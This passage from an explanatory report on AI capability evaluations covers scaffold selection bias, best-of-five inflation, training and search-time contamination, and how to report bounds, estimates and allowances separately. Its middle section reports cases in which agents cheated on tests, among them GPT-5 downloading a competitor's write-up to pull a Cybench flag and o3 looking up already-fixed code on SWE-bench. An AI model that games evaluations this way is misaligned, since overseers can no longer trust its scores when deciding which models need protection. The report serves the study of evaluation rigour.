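In practice, the errors are rarely independent, because the scaffolds share a model and usually the same tasks. If an easy set of tasks raises all five scores equally, it doesn't change which scaffold scores highest. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the bias for five scaffolds on 50 tasks falls from about 8 points to 6.

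Using separate development and test sets removes this bias. The evaluators choose the scaffold with the highest score on 50 development tasks, then run only that scaffold on 50 new ones. Its luck on the first set has no effect on the second, so its expected test score is 50% whichever scaffold they chose. The test score still has a standard error of 7 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

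The choice of scaffold can still be wrong. If one scaffold has a true rate of 60% and the other four 50%, the best one will score highest on 50 development tasks only about 63% of the time. The average test score will then be about 56%, which is accurate for the chosen scaffolds but 4 points below what the best one can do. Using more development tasks reduces this gap. Trying another scaffold after a disappointing test score brings back the upward bias, because the test set is then part of the selection.

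Picking the best agent separately for each task inflates scores much more. If five agents each have an independent 50% chance of success on every task, at least one will succeed on about 97% of tasks (1 − 0.5⁵). METR combined results from all its agents this way, and the "composite" had a time horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR used the composite only to check that its tasks could measure longer horizons than that model's, and warned that the figure was biased upwards and might include cheating.

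A best-of-five score is appropriate only for an attacker who can make five attempts and see which one worked.

### Answers from training data and the internet

A model can also do well because it has already seen the solution. In its 2024 procedure, METR tells evaluators to look for specific evidence of this before they exclude a task:

- The agent quotes large parts of an existing solution word for word.
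- The developer is known to have fine-tuned the model on the solution, or the solution appears many times in its training data.
- The agent scores highly despite poor reasoning or a poor grasp of the task.
- The agent writes a working solution straight out on a task where METR's guide says that people need to experiment and debug.

When there is good evidence that memorisation raised a task's score significantly, the evaluator drops the task and recalculates the weights of the others. An unusually high score isn't enough evidence on its own. If it were, a developer could remove the most worrying results by calling them memorised. If several tasks are dropped, the evaluator may need to write new ones.

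Even if the training data has been filtered, an agent may be able to find the answer during the test. CAISI found cases of this on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, many of which have solutions online. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a competitor's write-up, searched it for text in the format of the flag, and submitted what it found. CAISI confirmed three such successes by GPT-5, one by OpenAI's older o3, and none by the other models it checked. Only 0.3% of Cybench logs contained such a success, but that average understates the effect on the two models responsible. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 solved two tasks by looking up newer versions of the code, in which someone had already fixed the problem.

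Search benchmarks are particularly prone to leaks because agents need the web to do the task. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage. The mildest is a search result whose address reveals the benchmark's name or the question's number. The next is a leak of the question's context, and the most serious is a page that contains both the question and its answer. Longer searches give an agent more chances to find such a page, so leaks might explain part of the gains from larger budgets and context management on BrowseComp.

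Cutting off the internet prevents most of these leaks, but it can make a score too low. CAISI saw agents use the internet legitimately to install software, read documentation and look up the factors of large numbers. It now runs coding tests offline, and in cyber tests it lets agents install software and visit approved sites. It also rewrote its rules for CVE-Bench so that agents may download a program's source code, as a human researcher would, but may not look up details of the flaw.

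Evaluators then have to enforce those rules. CAISI found that its automated reviewers became more reliable when it gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. At first, it deliberately made the reviewers too suspicious, because people could dismiss false alarms but would never see the cases the reviewers missed.

Offline tests can leak answers too. CAISI's agents found one Cybench flag in a configuration file that someone had accidentally left accessible. Memory that an agent keeps from earlier test tasks can also leak answers.

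### The costs of the two errors

Underestimating a dangerous model is usually worse than overestimating a safe one, but an evaluator doesn't need to inflate the score to take account of that. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss if it is dangerous and unprotected, and C the cost of protecting it. If protection prevents the whole loss and costs nothing extra when it turns out to be needed, protecting the model is worthwhile when

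p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L).

If the loss would be 20 times the cost of protection, a developer should act when there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. That threshold already accounts for the loss being larger than the cost, so raising the estimate of the chance as well would count the difference twice.

Adding a safety margin at every stage makes this worse. Suppose an evaluation has four sources of error (the tasks, the scaffold, the token budget and the treatment of cheating), and for each one there is a 95% chance that the true time horizon is less than twice the estimate. Doubling the estimate once for each source multiplies it by 16. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, that gives about 99.95% confidence. Multiplying by 4 is enough for 95%, because four large errors in the same direction are unlikely.

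With that multiplier, an evaluator would treat a model with a one-hour horizon as if it had a 16-hour one. Almost every recent model would cross almost any threshold, so developers could no longer use the evaluation to identify which models needed protection. Developers who expect that result also have less reason to pay for careful tests. A large multiplier makes sense only if the errors are likely to share a cause, for example if a broken tool wasted tokens and also led the agent to cheat.

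### Separating the bound, the estimate and the allowance

Evaluators can avoid hidden margins by reporting what they measured separately from what they added. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much of this:

| What the figure represents | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, with cheating counted as failure | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
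| Faulty tasks removed and cheating counted as success | 5 h 15 min (2 h to 17 h 24 min) |
| Worst case for OpenAI's models by April 2026 | 13 h 25 min |
| Upper limit used to judge the risk | 20 h |

METR's worst case is the 97.5th percentile of projections made from many bootstrap samples of its data. For each sample, METR estimated the model's horizon and how fast OpenAI's models had been improving, then projected that growth forward. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release.

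GPT-5.6 Sol came out after that forecast period, and METR tested it on a larger set of tasks, so it is an imperfect test of the forecast. But its horizon was below the 20-hour limit when cheating counted as failure and far above it under the other two ways of scoring cheating, so a margin for future progress can't make up for uncertainty about how to score the runs.

When an agent has cheated, the best remedy is often to close the loophole and run those tasks again. In an invented example, an agent makes one attempt at each of 60 test tasks. It solves 24 honestly, cheats on 6 and fails the other 30. After the evaluators close the loopholes, it solves 3 of the 6. They also judge, from the record of earlier models, that better scaffolds will probably add about 10 points over the next six months for the criminal group they are concerned about. They could report:

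| Part of the result | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on these tasks | 40% | 24 honest successes on the first attempt, checked by a person |
| Best estimate | 45% (33% to 58%) | 27 successes after the reruns, with a 95% confidence interval |
| Allowance for future elicitation | +10 points | A judgement about one group over six months |

If the developer has promised extra protection at 60%, the best estimate plus the allowance, 55%, falls just below the threshold. The confidence interval is wide enough that the developer should probably pay for more test tasks before relying on that result. An outside reviewer who thinks better scaffolds could add 20 points can change the last row, get 65%, and argue that the developer should apply the protection now.
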